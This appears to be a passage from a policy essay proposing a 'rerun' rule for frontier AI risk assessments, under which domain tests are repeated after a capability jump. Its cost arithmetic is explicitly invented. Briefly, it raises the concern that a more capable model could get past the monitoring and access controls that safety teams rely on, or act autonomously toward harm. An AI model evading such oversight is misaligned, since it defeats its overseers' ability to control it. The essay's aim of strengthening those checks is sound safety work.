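A rerun takes much less staff time than a full combined assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full assessment covers 40 scenarios at ten staff-days each, while a rerun takes 15 staff-days in each of four domains. The full assessment would take 400 staff-days and the rerun 60. If the developer's models made five such jumps a year, the developer would spend 300 staff-days on reruns, compared with 2,000 on repeated full assessments.

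Reruns can also keep up with new models more easily. Anthropic planned in February to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August report described its models as they stood on 15 July. Mowshowitz comments that a delay of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Companies already do something partly similar. Anthropic has to discuss how a significantly more capable model affects its previous Risk Report (*Section 2*). For Claude Mythos Preview, which came between the two full reports, Anthropic published a separate risk report on whether the model might act autonomously in ways that contributed to later harm. The model's system card covered chemical and biological tests. A rerun rule would combine such checks and specify in advance which jump in capability requires them. OpenAI's possible report on safeguards against misalignment would have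 a similar trigger, but would add one report instead of repeating the tests in every domain.

The developer would have to repeat the right tests. If a model has become more autonomous, biologists should test it with its tools and let it correct its mistakes, because it may do no better than before on exam questions. If its cyber skill has jumped, each team should also check whether the model can get past the monitoring and access controls the team relies on, since capability tests alone would not show that a safeguard no longer works.

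Some laboratory studies take too long to repeat for every model. The developer could start with automated tests and run the slower studies if the results had changed or were hard to interpret. Until those studies finished, it could limit the model's access to the tools that caused concern.

The rule's main weakness is that it produces separate results and no total, so the developer may not notice when small increases in several domains add up to a large one. To prevent this, one person should compare all the new results with the old ones, even when every team reports that its domain is within the limit. A full assessment, perhaps once a year, could check for pathways across several domains that none of the regular tests cover.

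The rule also fails if the developer doesn't notice the jump. Once a model gets top marks in an autonomy test, that test can't show whether its successor is better, and Anthropic's August comment suggests that this has already happened. The safest response is to repeat the other domains' tests for each new model until the developer has a harder autonomy test.
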